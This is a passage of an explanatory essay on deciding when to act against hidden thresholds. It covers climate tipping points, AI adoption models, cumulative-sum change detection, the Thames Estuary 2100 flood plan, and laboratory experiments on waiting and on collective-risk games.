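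Suppose, in the first example with a line certain to exist, that each step gains 10 and crossing the line loses 55. The first step has an expected loss of 5.5, so it is worth taking. The expected loss rises to 9.2 at the fifth step, which is still just worth taking, and to 11 at the sixth, which is not. The best plan is to take five steps and stop for good, without finding out where the line was. Tsur and Zemel (1996) reached a similar result for a pollutant with an unknown critical level. In Pindyck's summary, the best policy keeps the stock of pollution within a fixed interval.

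Stopping forgoes gains if the line is far away, so information from another source is valuable. A survey that reliably showed whether the sixth step would cross the line would be worth 8, because there is an 80% chance that it would show the step to be safe, allowing a gain of 10. Waiting without a survey would be worth nothing, because time alone provides no information about where the line is.

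The arithmetic also assumes that a crossing is obvious at once. Often there is a detection delay, the time between a real change and when the data reliably show it. Suppose the effects of a crossing appear two steps late. Somebody who has taken six steps and seen no trouble knows only that the first four were safe. The line could be anywhere from 4 to 10, so they have a one in three chance of having already crossed it.

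### Tipping points and the price of carbon

Climate scientists call such lines tipping points. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds one to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. According to Wiskich (2019), the tipping point is equally likely to lie at any temperature between the present one and an upper bound, like the danger line between 0 and 10. The policymaker in the model watches how the climate responds in each period and rules out the temperatures that have proved safe. The model's main output is the optimal carbon tax, the charge per ton that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the harm they do.

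*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), an earlier version of the 2014 paper, found that possible tipping points raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% in the main cases. The stricter policy lowers peak warming by up to half a degree Celsius. In the 2014 version, tipping points add more to the tax as time passes. This is probably partly because each tenth of a degree of warming that passes safely leaves a smaller range where the hidden threshold could lie, which makes the next tenth riskier. The best response also depends on whether the tipping point makes the climate more sensitive to emissions or keeps greenhouse gases in the atmosphere longer.

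Lontzek and colleagues (2015) used a model of the same general type but found a carbon price that starts considerably higher and then grows more slowly. Both models support a stricter policy than a model without tipping points would, but they differ on timing and imply opposite choices for a government deciding between a strong start and a steep increase later.

Both models rely on assumptions about where the danger line might be. Pindyck had already complained that studies with catastrophes largely assume the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence, and that little work existed on where the tipping points might be. The upper bound on the line's location is also an assumption. In the simple example, if the line lay anywhere from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the risk on the seventh step would be 7% instead of 25%, and six safe steps would not show which range was right. Lemoine and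 Traeger partly address this by making their policymaker averse to ambiguity, meaning that the policymaker dislikes not knowing the odds. In principle, this aversion can strengthen or weaken the case for a higher tax, but it strengthened the case in their numerical model.

### News that comes with time and news that comes with use

Surveys and steps both produce information, but only steps expose anyone to the danger. Two recent models of AI adoption reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about whether the information comes from surveys or steps.

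In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their numerical example, the chance of this is 20%, a disaster that is going to happen takes twenty years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the new technology by then cannot switch back. A more capable technology does more damage when misused.

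In this model, the probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after twenty years without one, and to about 3% after forty. A planner should therefore let sectors switch to the new technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least harm. Adoption is complete after about forty years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

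If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost sixty years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it also moves more of the total benefit into the distant future, so a few years of delay sacrifice relatively little of it. Adoption of the faster technology still starts earlier, and caution slows it only later. By their formula, the first sector should switch after about nine years with the faster technology and eighteen with the slower one.

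The result holds only if the harms are large. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the output the technology produces there, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead. The two technologies in the example also start out equally good, so early delay sacrifices almost no output. Holding back a technology that was already far ahead would sacrifice more.

The most important assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that the disaster becomes apparent at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his model, people can discover harm only where they use the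 technology, and are more likely to discover it when more of them use it.

A small example with the structure of Gans's model shows how much it matters whether people learn about harm from use or from laboratory research. Full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 a year for two years. If the technology is harmful, full use also causes damage of 30 a year. When people learn from use, the chance of discovering the harm in the first year equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. When they learn from laboratory research, they know after a year whether the technology is harmful, however widely it is used.

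| How news arrives | Can users switch back? | Best first-year use if harm is 30% likely | Best first-year use if harm is 35% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | either | 100% | 0% |
| From use | yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | no | 58% | 46% |
| From a laboratory | yes | 100% | 0% |
| From a laboratory | no | 0% | 0% |

At 35%, the technology loses 0.5 a year on average, so without learning nobody should adopt it. If using the technology reveals whether it is harmful, and users can switch back, everybody should adopt it at once. The planner accepts a small expected loss in the first year for a 65% chance of gaining 10 in the second. If a laboratory can find out instead, waiting for its result is better because it avoids the first-year loss.

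When adoption is permanent, the result in the bottom row is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to hold back. When planners learn from using the technology, one who was inclined to adopt it fully should slow down, and one who was inclined to refuse it should try it on a limited scale. Gans's own comparison has this pattern, and he says his conclusions differ from Acemoglu and Lensman's because the news comes from a different source. In both models, permanence is a reason for caution.

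Kelly and Kolstad (1999) had found a similar effect in climate policy. Pindyck reports their result that the ability to learn can justify higher emissions now, because scientists learn more about how the climate responds when concentrations of greenhouse gases are higher. Few people would recommend warming the planet for this purpose, because it could cross a hidden danger line. Learning by use is worthwhile when the first signs of harm are small enough to survive and early enough to act on. If the first clear sign is the crossing itself, the information comes too late to prevent the damage. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which mostly leave time to respond, so his model is a poor guide to a catastrophe that would end any chance to learn and adjust.

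Each harm has to be assessed separately to see which assumption fits, and sometimes both problems occur together. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example of permanence. Once pupils rely on language models, schools may be unable to withdraw the models even if they damage learning. Gans uses education to show the limits of laboratory trials, which may find that AI makes students easier to demotivate and harder to assess but will miss how teaching adapts over several years. If both arguments hold for schools, the third row of the table applies, and the best course is a partial rollout.

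Firms bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so in Acemoglu and Lensman's model they adopt a new technology too early. A tax on its use can correct this if regulators know the likely damage in each sector. A cruder remedy is to let low-risk sectors choose freely and bar the others from using it until the chance of a disaster has fallen far enough. If Gans is right that evidence about harm comes from use, the low-risk sectors would also supply some of that evidence, though regulators would learn little about the risk to power grids from years of safe use in advertising.

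## Setting a trigger early enough: detection theory and flood defences

In the calculations so far, the council either knew how high the risk was or learned it on a fixed day. Real tide gauge readings vary from year to year, so a council that has promised to act on a change needs time to work out whether the change has happened, and then more time to build. The trigger has to be some way below the danger line to allow for both delays. Statisticians have a good theory of the first delay, and flood engineers have practical experience of both.

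### Telling a change from noise

Suppose the council takes regular readings of some quantity. In normal times they average zero, with a standard deviation of one. At an unknown moment the average jumps to one and stays there. The simplest alarm goes off when a single reading exceeds a threshold. If the council accepts one false alarm per 1,000 readings, it should set the threshold at 3.09. After the jump, each reading has only a 1.8% chance of exceeding it, so the alarm takes about 55 readings on average to go off.

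Most of those 55 readings were a little high, but the simple alarm made no use of them. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings, a method now called the cumulative-sum test. Bourazas explains in lecture slides on quality control that accumulated evidence can reveal a small but lasting shift much faster than single readings can.

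The council first gives each reading a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that reading would be after the change than before it. In this example, the score works out as the reading minus 0.5. The council then adds the score to a running total, and if the total falls below zero, resets it to zero. It raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the general formula, which here becomes

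new total = max(0, old total + reading − 0.5).

| Reading | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The reset matters because the average score in normal times is −0.5. Without it, a hundred normal readings would bring the total to about −50, and the council would need another hundred readings after the change just to get back to zero.

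The council chooses h by deciding how often it can tolerate a false alarm. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that the average run of readings before a false alarm is at least e^h, so a threshold of log 1,000, or about 6.9, keeps false alarms to an average of at most one per 1,000 readings. After the change, the score averages +0.5 per reading, so the total takes about 6.9 / 0.5 = 14 readings to reach the threshold.

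In general, the detection delay is roughly the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the information per reading, which is the average score after the change. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives this delay as the lower limit for any test when false alarms are very rare. A shift of m standard deviations yields m²/2 per reading. A shift of half a standard deviation therefore yields only 0.125 per reading, and takes about 55 readings to detect if false alarms occur about once every 1,000 readings.

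| Size of the shift | One false alarm per 100 readings | Per 1,000 | Per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 | 28 |
| ½ | 37 | 55 | 111 |
| ¼ | 147 | 221 | 442 |

*Approximate number of readings between a change and the alarm.*

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, but halving the size of the shift quadruples it. A council that wants earlier warning therefore gains little by tolerating more false alarms and does better to collect more information. Four gauges with independent errors, each showing a shift of half a standard deviation, together provide 0.5 nats of information per round of readings, which cuts the delay from 55 rounds with one gauge to 14. The gain is smaller if the same storms disturb all four.

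The rule overstates the delay when false alarms are fairly common, because e^h is only a lower limit. At exactly one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the council could use a lower threshold and detect the two shifts in about 10 and 31 readings instead of 14 and 55.

No test is quickest for every possible date of the change. The statistician Gary Lorden therefore proposed in 1971 judging tests by their worst case, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work. Later work proved that Page's test is exactly optimal by that standard. But the proof assumes the council knows what change to look for. A test tuned to a shift of one standard deviation takes about 400 readings to catch a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly twice as long as a test tuned to the smaller shift.

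Unlike the tide, a person might try to escape notice. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies changes that come closer to normal readings as the limit on false alarms gets stricter. Each reading then gives less information about the change, so the standard rule for the detection delay no longer applies as it stands.

Slowly rising risks seldom jump, so a change in one shows up gradually. Suppose the sea has been rising at 5 millimetres a year and the rate doubles to 10, while yearly averages scatter by 30 millimetres around the trend. The sea is 5 millimetres above the old trend after one year and 50 millimetres above it after ten, so each reading is more informative than the last. A test designed for this change, with one false alarm per 1,000 years, takes about eleven years to detect it. Allowing ten times as many false alarms would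 shorten that by less than two years.

### How far below the line

The town's trigger must allow for the sea's rise during detection as well as during construction. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year and the two delays add up to twenty years, the trigger should be set 100 millimetres below the line. For a line at half a metre, that puts the trigger at 400 millimetres.

Many dangers grow exponentially, as an epidemic does in its first weeks. Suppose an indicator doubles every four months, and detection and preparation together take sixteen months. The indicator will double four times before the precaution is ready, so the trigger should be set at one-sixteenth of the danger line. In general, the trigger should be set at 2^(−T/d) times the danger line, where T is the total delay and d is the doubling time.

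| Assumption | Rising sea, line at 500 mm | Doubling indicator |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 400 mm | 1/16 of the line |
| Delay a quarter longer | 375 mm | 1/32 |
| Growth a third faster | 367 mm | 1/40 |
| Delay cut by half | 450 mm | 1/4 |

*Where the trigger belongs.*

Mistakes have much worse consequences in the right-hand column. If the council expects the indicator to double every four months and it doubles every three, it reaches the line after a year and is at two and a half times the line when the precaution is ready. By contrast, a sea that rises a third faster than expected overshoots by 33 millimetres.

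A trigger at one-sixteenth of the line is also hard to defend when it fires, because nothing bad has happened yet and the indicator may barely stand out from its normal scatter. Things that double several times often level off afterwards, and the data may look the same at this stage whether they will or not. An early trigger on fast growth will therefore produce some false alarms. The easiest way to reduce them is usually to shorten the delay. If doing the design work and getting permits in advance halves the sixteen months, the council can wait until the indicator is a quarter of the way to the line and see two more doublings before it commits.

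A fixed trigger also depends on knowing the rate of growth. The council could instead order the barrier when today's level plus twenty years of rise at the current rate reaches the line. It would then order the barrier at 400 millimetres if the sea were rising 5 millimetres a year, and at 300 if it were rising 10. This rule corrects for acceleration, but it multiplies any error in the rate by twenty. With yearly scatter of 30 millimetres, a rate fitted to ten years of data has a typical error of about 3.3 millimetres a year, which shifts the projected level by 66 millimetres.

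The same scatter would make the trigger in the Dutch sea dam study, a ten-year average rise of 10 millimetres a year, unreliable. If the sea were truly rising at that rate, the measured average would fall below 10 in half of all decades, and if it were rising at 5, the average would still reach 10 or more in about one decade in fifteen. Fitting the rate to twenty years of data cuts the error to about 1.2 millimetres a year, but the result is then an average over two decades, which hides a recent speed-up.

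### Statistical warnings of a tipping point

Page's test finds a change after it has happened. When nobody knows where the danger line is, a warning before the crossing would be much more useful, and some systems may give one. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes such warnings, concentrating on "critical slowing down", the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances.

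A ball in a bowl behaves this way. If the sides of the bowl get shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after each knock. Successive readings of its position then resemble each other more, because the ball is more likely to still be off-centre at the next reading. The swings also get larger, because the effects of several knocks accumulate. If a fraction a of each deviation survives until the next reading, the variance of the readings is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), so it grows about fourfold as a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A scientist can look for both signs without knowing where the tipping point is.

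Detecting a rise in a takes a long record. An estimate of a from fifty readings has a typical error of about 0.12 when the true value is 0.5. If a rises to 0.7, estimates from two stretches of fifty readings will differ by 0.2 on average, but the typical error in that difference is 0.16, too large to be confident that a has risen. Stretches of two hundred readings would reduce the error to 0.08, but collecting two of them at one reading a year would take four centuries. The method also fails when a sudden blow knocks the ball out of a bowl that is still deep, because there is no slowing to detect beforehand.

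The best-known attempt to predict a date from these signs concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004, so Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic since 1870 as a proxy in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). They found rising variance and rising similarity between successive readings, fitted a model of an approaching tipping point, and estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

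In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) objected that the estimate depends on choices the data cannot settle. The method assumes that the system will keep approaching a tipping point in a particular simple way. It also assumes that the temperature record faithfully tracks the currents. But the number and quality of the measurements changed greatly over 150 years, and that alone can alter the variance. When they applied the same method to other temperature records and other stand-ins for the currents, the estimated date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

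Climate models have not settled the question either. Baker and colleagues (2025) ran 34 of them with extreme greenhouse-gas levels or large flows of fresh water into the North Atlantic. The circulation weakened but did not stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined simulations that continue past 2100 and found that the deep northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in every model run on a high-emission path. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns whether any overturning survives and the second concerns whether the part that warms northern Europe survives.

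A range of seventy years, let alone six thousand, is of little use to a government deciding on a precaution with a thirty-year lead time. The government could still treat slowing as a reason to pay for better measurements, which cost far less than a barrier and would shorten the detection delay. But a trigger based on these statistics would probably either fire too late or fire because the instruments had changed.

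### Adaptive pathways

Planners can decide in advance how to respond as a danger line gets closer, even if they can't predict when that will happen. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat, 2013) sets out a method for this, using water management in the Rhine delta as an example. Planners first work out the conditions under which each possible measure would no longer meet its aims, such as half a metre of rise for the town's wall. This danger line is the measure's "adaptation tipping point". They then use climate scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive, which gives each measure an early and a late "sell-by date".

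Next they ask which measures could take over from one that has expired. They draw these options as a map, like that of an underground railway, with measures as lines and transfers as stations. Some lines run to the end of the century and others stop earlier. Some first measures rule out later ones, for instance when houses are built on land that a wider dike would need. The council picks a first measure that leaves good transfers open. It also records which indicators it will watch and at what reading it will start preparing for the next transfer.

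To use a pathway map, the council needs to know only the level at which each measure fails, which engineers can often calculate. It doesn't need the volatility of the risk, as it would for the investment formula in the theory of waiting. However, the map doesn't show how much to pay to keep a transfer open. Each transfer also has its own lead time, so the council has to calculate the readings that start preparation in the same way as any other trigger.

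### The Thames plan in practice

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, has used this approach since the government approved it in 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a summary of the plan's first review, describes a plan for 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 that the agency can adapt for a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures, the number of people at risk and public attitudes.

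The clearest danger line in the plan is a limit on how often the Thames Barrier closes. Walls upstream of the barrier keep out ordinary high tides, and it closes when a higher tide would spill over them. As the sea rises, more tides reach that height. Each closure leaves less time for maintenance, so the barrier becomes less reliable. The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), sets the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the walls lets higher tides pass without a closure, so the deadline for raising them is the date when the agency expects to reach the limit.

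The number of closures would make a poor trigger. The barrier had closed almost 200 times by early 2021, about five times a year, but 94 of those closures fell in three years: 24 in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14. The 50 closures in 2013–14 equalled the limit, but exceptionally high river flows caused most of them, and no lasting rise followed. The counts vary so much that a doubling of the average from five to ten closures a year would be a shift of about half a standard deviation. At one reading a year and one false alarm a century, the rule for the cumulative-sum test implies a delay of roughly thirty years in detecting that shift, though this estimate is crude because the counts are so uneven. A jump to an average of 50 would show at once, but the barrier would already be at its limit.

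In 2021 the agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures. It forecasts closures by combining projections of sea-level rise with a steadier quantity, the average height of the highest regular tides.

False alarms also occur in the barrier's daily operation. Its operators must decide before the tide arrives, so they sometimes close the gates against water that would have stayed within the walls, and these closures count towards the 50. The plan assumes that forecasts of high tides will be accurate to within 20 centimetres by 2040. If they aren't, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls sooner. The agency also intends to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods by 2035, which would leave more closures for tidal floods but increase the flood risk in parts of west London.

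| Work | Date in the 2012 plan | Date since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the future barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Future barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

None of these dates moved because a gauge reached a preset reading. The first review, in 2016, found that the sea at Southend had risen about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan assumed. It found no discernible trend in storm surges, river flows or closures, and the agency left every date unchanged. The ten-year review put the rise at 3.6 millimetres a year for 1990 to 2018, compared with 1.4 for the whole period since 1911. The difference between 4.5 and 3.6 is within the scatter expected in such short records. River flows were even harder to interpret. Over thirty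 years, 93% of the series had risen, but the agency couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or chance.

Observed sea levels were still close to what the plan expected, and London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) gave this as a reason to leave the 2070 barrier date unchanged. The upstream deadline moved earlier mostly because of a new forecast. The Environment Agency had switched to the highest scenario in the 2018 national climate projections, in which the sea at Southend rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and had corrected its estimate of present high tides upwards. The agency also cited improved climate models when it announced the 2050 deadline. For the downstream defences, a corrected estimate of present storm tides supported a later date instead.

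This is a sensible way to run the plan, given the long detection delay. A forecast can use knowledge about ice sheets and emissions that no gauge at Southend will show for decades. But it leaves more room for argument than a gauge reading does. Whoever chooses the scenario can change the date, and a less careful agency could postpone it whenever money was short.

According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the agency will raise the defences to the same heights even if the dates move. For example, some upstream walls will need another 50 centimetres by 2050. Landowners can therefore design for the right height before anyone knows exactly when they'll need it. The agency also wants to secure land for a new barrier ready for 2050. To keep its choice of option open until 2040, it needs rights to land for every option, and it has marked two areas of interest,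 of four and seven square kilometres, on a river where land is scarce.

The decision may not be able to wait until 2040, the date set in the plan. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected. A replacement could take up to thirty years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes the full thirty years, the decision needs to be made between 2020 and 2030. The agency already intends to reassess all its options by 2030, which would be just in time for a barrier needed by 2060, but a thirty-year project to replace it by 2050 would have had to start in 2020.

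The same report projects 50 closures a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. If that is right, the walls are the more urgent problem. Raising them would also reduce the strain on the barrier, though it wouldn't help against storm tides too high for the barrier. The plan therefore had less margin than it appeared to have in 2023, even though the agency had reviewed it on time and moved its dates in the right direction.

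### What makes a trigger usable

The Thames record and the detection arithmetic suggest that a trigger needs four properties. Its indicator must be observable, and the trigger must fire early enough, be tied to a stated action, and bind someone to take that action.

The first is harder than it sounds, even in a well-funded plan. In 2016 the agency had no data on waves, no results for its indicator on land-use planning, and no accurate way to measure the mudflats and salt marshes it had promised to protect. Later the pandemic forced it to cancel a survey of public attitudes. An indicator that nobody has measured can't trigger action, and it is easy to mistake missing data for good news. Even a measured indicator may vary too much to reveal a change in time, as the closures do. Before adopting an indicator, a council can use past readings to work out how long it would take to detect a change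 of the size it fears.

Whether a trigger is early enough depends as much on the lead time as on the danger. Lead times tend to grow once someone plans the work in detail, as the agency's allowance for planning the downstream defences did. If the sea rises by a steady 5 millimetres a year, the extra five to ten years of lead time lower the right trigger by 25 to 50 millimetres. Planners therefore need to recalculate the trigger whenever the construction estimate changes, even if the sea has risen as expected.

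Agreeing in advance what action a reading will trigger saves the months that people otherwise spend deciding what the reading means. London's flood walls show how this can work on a small scale. The agency aims to keep 98% of them at or above their required condition. By the ten-year review the share had slipped from 98.6% to 97.5%, and the agency moved the walls that fell short to the front of its maintenance programme. For sea level, the agreed action is only a review of the dates, which does not commit the agency to building anything.

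Somebody must also have the duty, the power and the money to act. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's more than 3,000 fixed defences, or 39% of their length, and the rest belong to other organisations and landowners. In London, an act of 1879 lets the agency repair a neglected wall and charge the owner. Outside the area the act covers, it has no express power to make owners do the work. The updated plan provides for delivery plans with deadlines for each organisation, according to *What needs to be done across the estuary*. The agency also committed to publishing a strategy by 2025 for covering the gap between government funds and projected costs.

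Flood plans mostly bind public bodies that want the defences to work. The capital triggers in bank regulation bind supervisors who may have reasons to ignore a breach, and AI companies' capability thresholds bind the companies that wrote them.

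## Laboratory experiments on waiting and on shared thresholds

The formulas for waiting and the tests for detecting a change describe what an ideal decision-maker would do. Economists and psychologists have given volunteers small versions of both problems, with real money at stake, and compared their choices with the ideal ones. In other experiments, several players have to pay for the precaution together, a difficulty that a single council doesn't face.

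### Learning to wait

In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) turned the investment-threshold problem into a computer game. A value moved up and down at random, with a slight upward drift. At any moment the player could pay a fixed cost and collect the value, which ended the round. The opportunity could vanish without warning, and then the player got nothing. The best strategy is to wait until the value reaches a certain multiple of the cost, as in the formula for the council's precaution.

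An earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports that 69 people played 80 rounds each. When the best multiple was low, they acted close to the right moment on average. When it was higher, they acted too early at first but came close to the best strategy by the last 20 rounds. They also adjusted too little when the experimenters changed the volatility or the chance that the opportunity would vanish.

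In the version that called for the most patience, it was best to act at about 1.8 times the cost. By the formula for waiting, a player who acts early, at 1.4 times the cost, gives up only about 12% of the average winnings, a loss that would be hard to notice in any single round.

Players seem to have learned from regret. In the model that Oprea and colleagues fitted to the data, players responded reliably after losing money by acting too early. Missing an opportunity had a stronger effect on average, but the effect varied more between players. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) describe the result as "intuitive heuristics", learned after a poor start.

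A council orders its barrier only once, so the early rounds are probably a better guide to its behaviour than the last twenty. But the early rounds don't show that people take precautions too early. The game's irreversible act brings a gain, and a player too impatient to wait for a gain might also fell a forest too soon.

Rivals make people act earlier still. In *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008), 72 people played a similar game in groups of three, and only the first to act got anything. Under the settings that most favored waiting, a player whose cost is 65 should wait until the value reaches 117 when playing alone, but only until about 70 against two rivals. Players acted at much lower values when they had rivals, and changes in the upward drift and in the chance of vanishing no longer had much effect on when they acted. This supports Pindyck's point that a firm with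 competitors gains little from the option to wait. But a race for a prize is a poor guide to shared precautions, where each party may prefer to let the others go first.

### Noticing a change

Players in the waiting game could see the value exactly, but Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied people who saw only noisy signs of a change. Forty volunteers at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw coloured balls, at first from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each ball, the volunteers stated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew what was in the urns and how likely a switch was at each draw, which was enough to calculate that probability.

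Suppose the first ball is blue. If the red urn is 60% red, the blue urn is 60% blue, and the chance of a switch is 2%, the probability that the computer has switched is only 3%. That probability is 69% if the red urn is 90% red, the blue urn is 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 20%.

The volunteers paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the urns and the switching rate. Massey and Wu call this system neglect. In their fitted model, people treated a 2% chance of a switch as if it were about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as if it were 10%. When a blue ball should have multiplied the odds of a switch by 1.5, people roughly doubled them, and when it should have multiplied them by 9, people multiplied them by about 5.5.

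People who make this mistake will react more strongly, relative to the correct response, when changes are rare and readings are noisy than when changes are common and readings are clear. Even so, the median response was too weak in 11 of the 12 conditions. Participants earned $11.62 on average, while perfect calculation would have earned $14.23. Feedback after every ten balls helped a little at first, but the improvement seemed to stop after about the fourth of the 18 trials.

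Tide-gauge readings are noisy and the sea level changes slowly, so a council that judges by eye may read too much into one high year. The cumulative-sum test guards against this because its scores account for how much the readings normally vary.

*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a brain-imaging study of 30 people, found the same pattern. However, the study's published reviews include another possible explanation: volunteers who meet many different conditions in one session treat each as closer to the average than it is. If so, an engineer who has watched one gauge for twenty years may not make the same mistake.

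The way a chart presents a gradual change also affects how large the change seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed some people a chart of a town's temperatures and others an equally strong trend in whether the town's lake had frozen each year. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change 0.4 standard deviations higher. This is a modest difference. If the ratings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen viewer of the lake chart would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the temperature chart about 61% of the time. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a post about the research, the lake viewers also thought the temperature had changed more.

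The temperatures are better for detecting the change. Reducing normally distributed readings to yes or no discards at least 36% of their information about a small shift, so a cumulative-sum test would need over 50% more readings. A council could use its tide gauge to decide when to build, and the number of days with a wet quay to explain the decision to residents. The volunteers only rated what they saw, so their ratings don't show whether residents would then pay more.

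### Paying for a precaution together

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) reports an experiment on shared precautions. Students in groups of six each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they lost it all with a probability they knew in advance. Half the groups reached the target when that probability was 90%, one in ten did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

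When the risk of loss is 90%, a player who pays a fair share keeps €20 if the group succeeds, while one who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps €4 on average. The groups that failed at this level of risk therefore acted against their own interests. When the risk is 50%, a player who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps €20 on average, as much as a fair contributor keeps in a successful group, so failure is less surprising.

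Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared a known threshold with an uncertain one, using 400 students in groups of ten at the University of Magdeburg. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. When the threshold was known, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

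When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it, and in each of the other two, one player fell far short of their pledge. When the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group bought only 77, compared with 151 when it was known. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of suffering it. The groups with an uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets than the groups with a known one, but they bought only about half of what they pledged.

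The reason is the value of one more chip to the player who buys it. Suppose the line is at 150 and the other nine players buy 135 chips. The tenth player's fifteenth chip costs €1 and prevents a loss of €15, so the player has good reason to buy it even though the pledges aren't binding. If the others buy nothing, any chips the tenth player buys are wasted. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because "everybody pays" and "nobody pays" are both stable. Talking beforehand helps the players settle on the better outcome.

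When the line is somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip bought within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Each player would like the others to buy chips but does better by not buying any, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The same temptation to free ride can arise when AI companies make safety commitments that depend on their competitors.

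If the range is w chips wide, one more chip is worth €15/w + €0.05 to its buyer. That covers the chip's €1 price only if w is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), the same researchers tested whether behaviour changes at that width.

| Where the line may lie | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
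|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicted. The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so this was more an extension of the earlier experiment than an independent replication.

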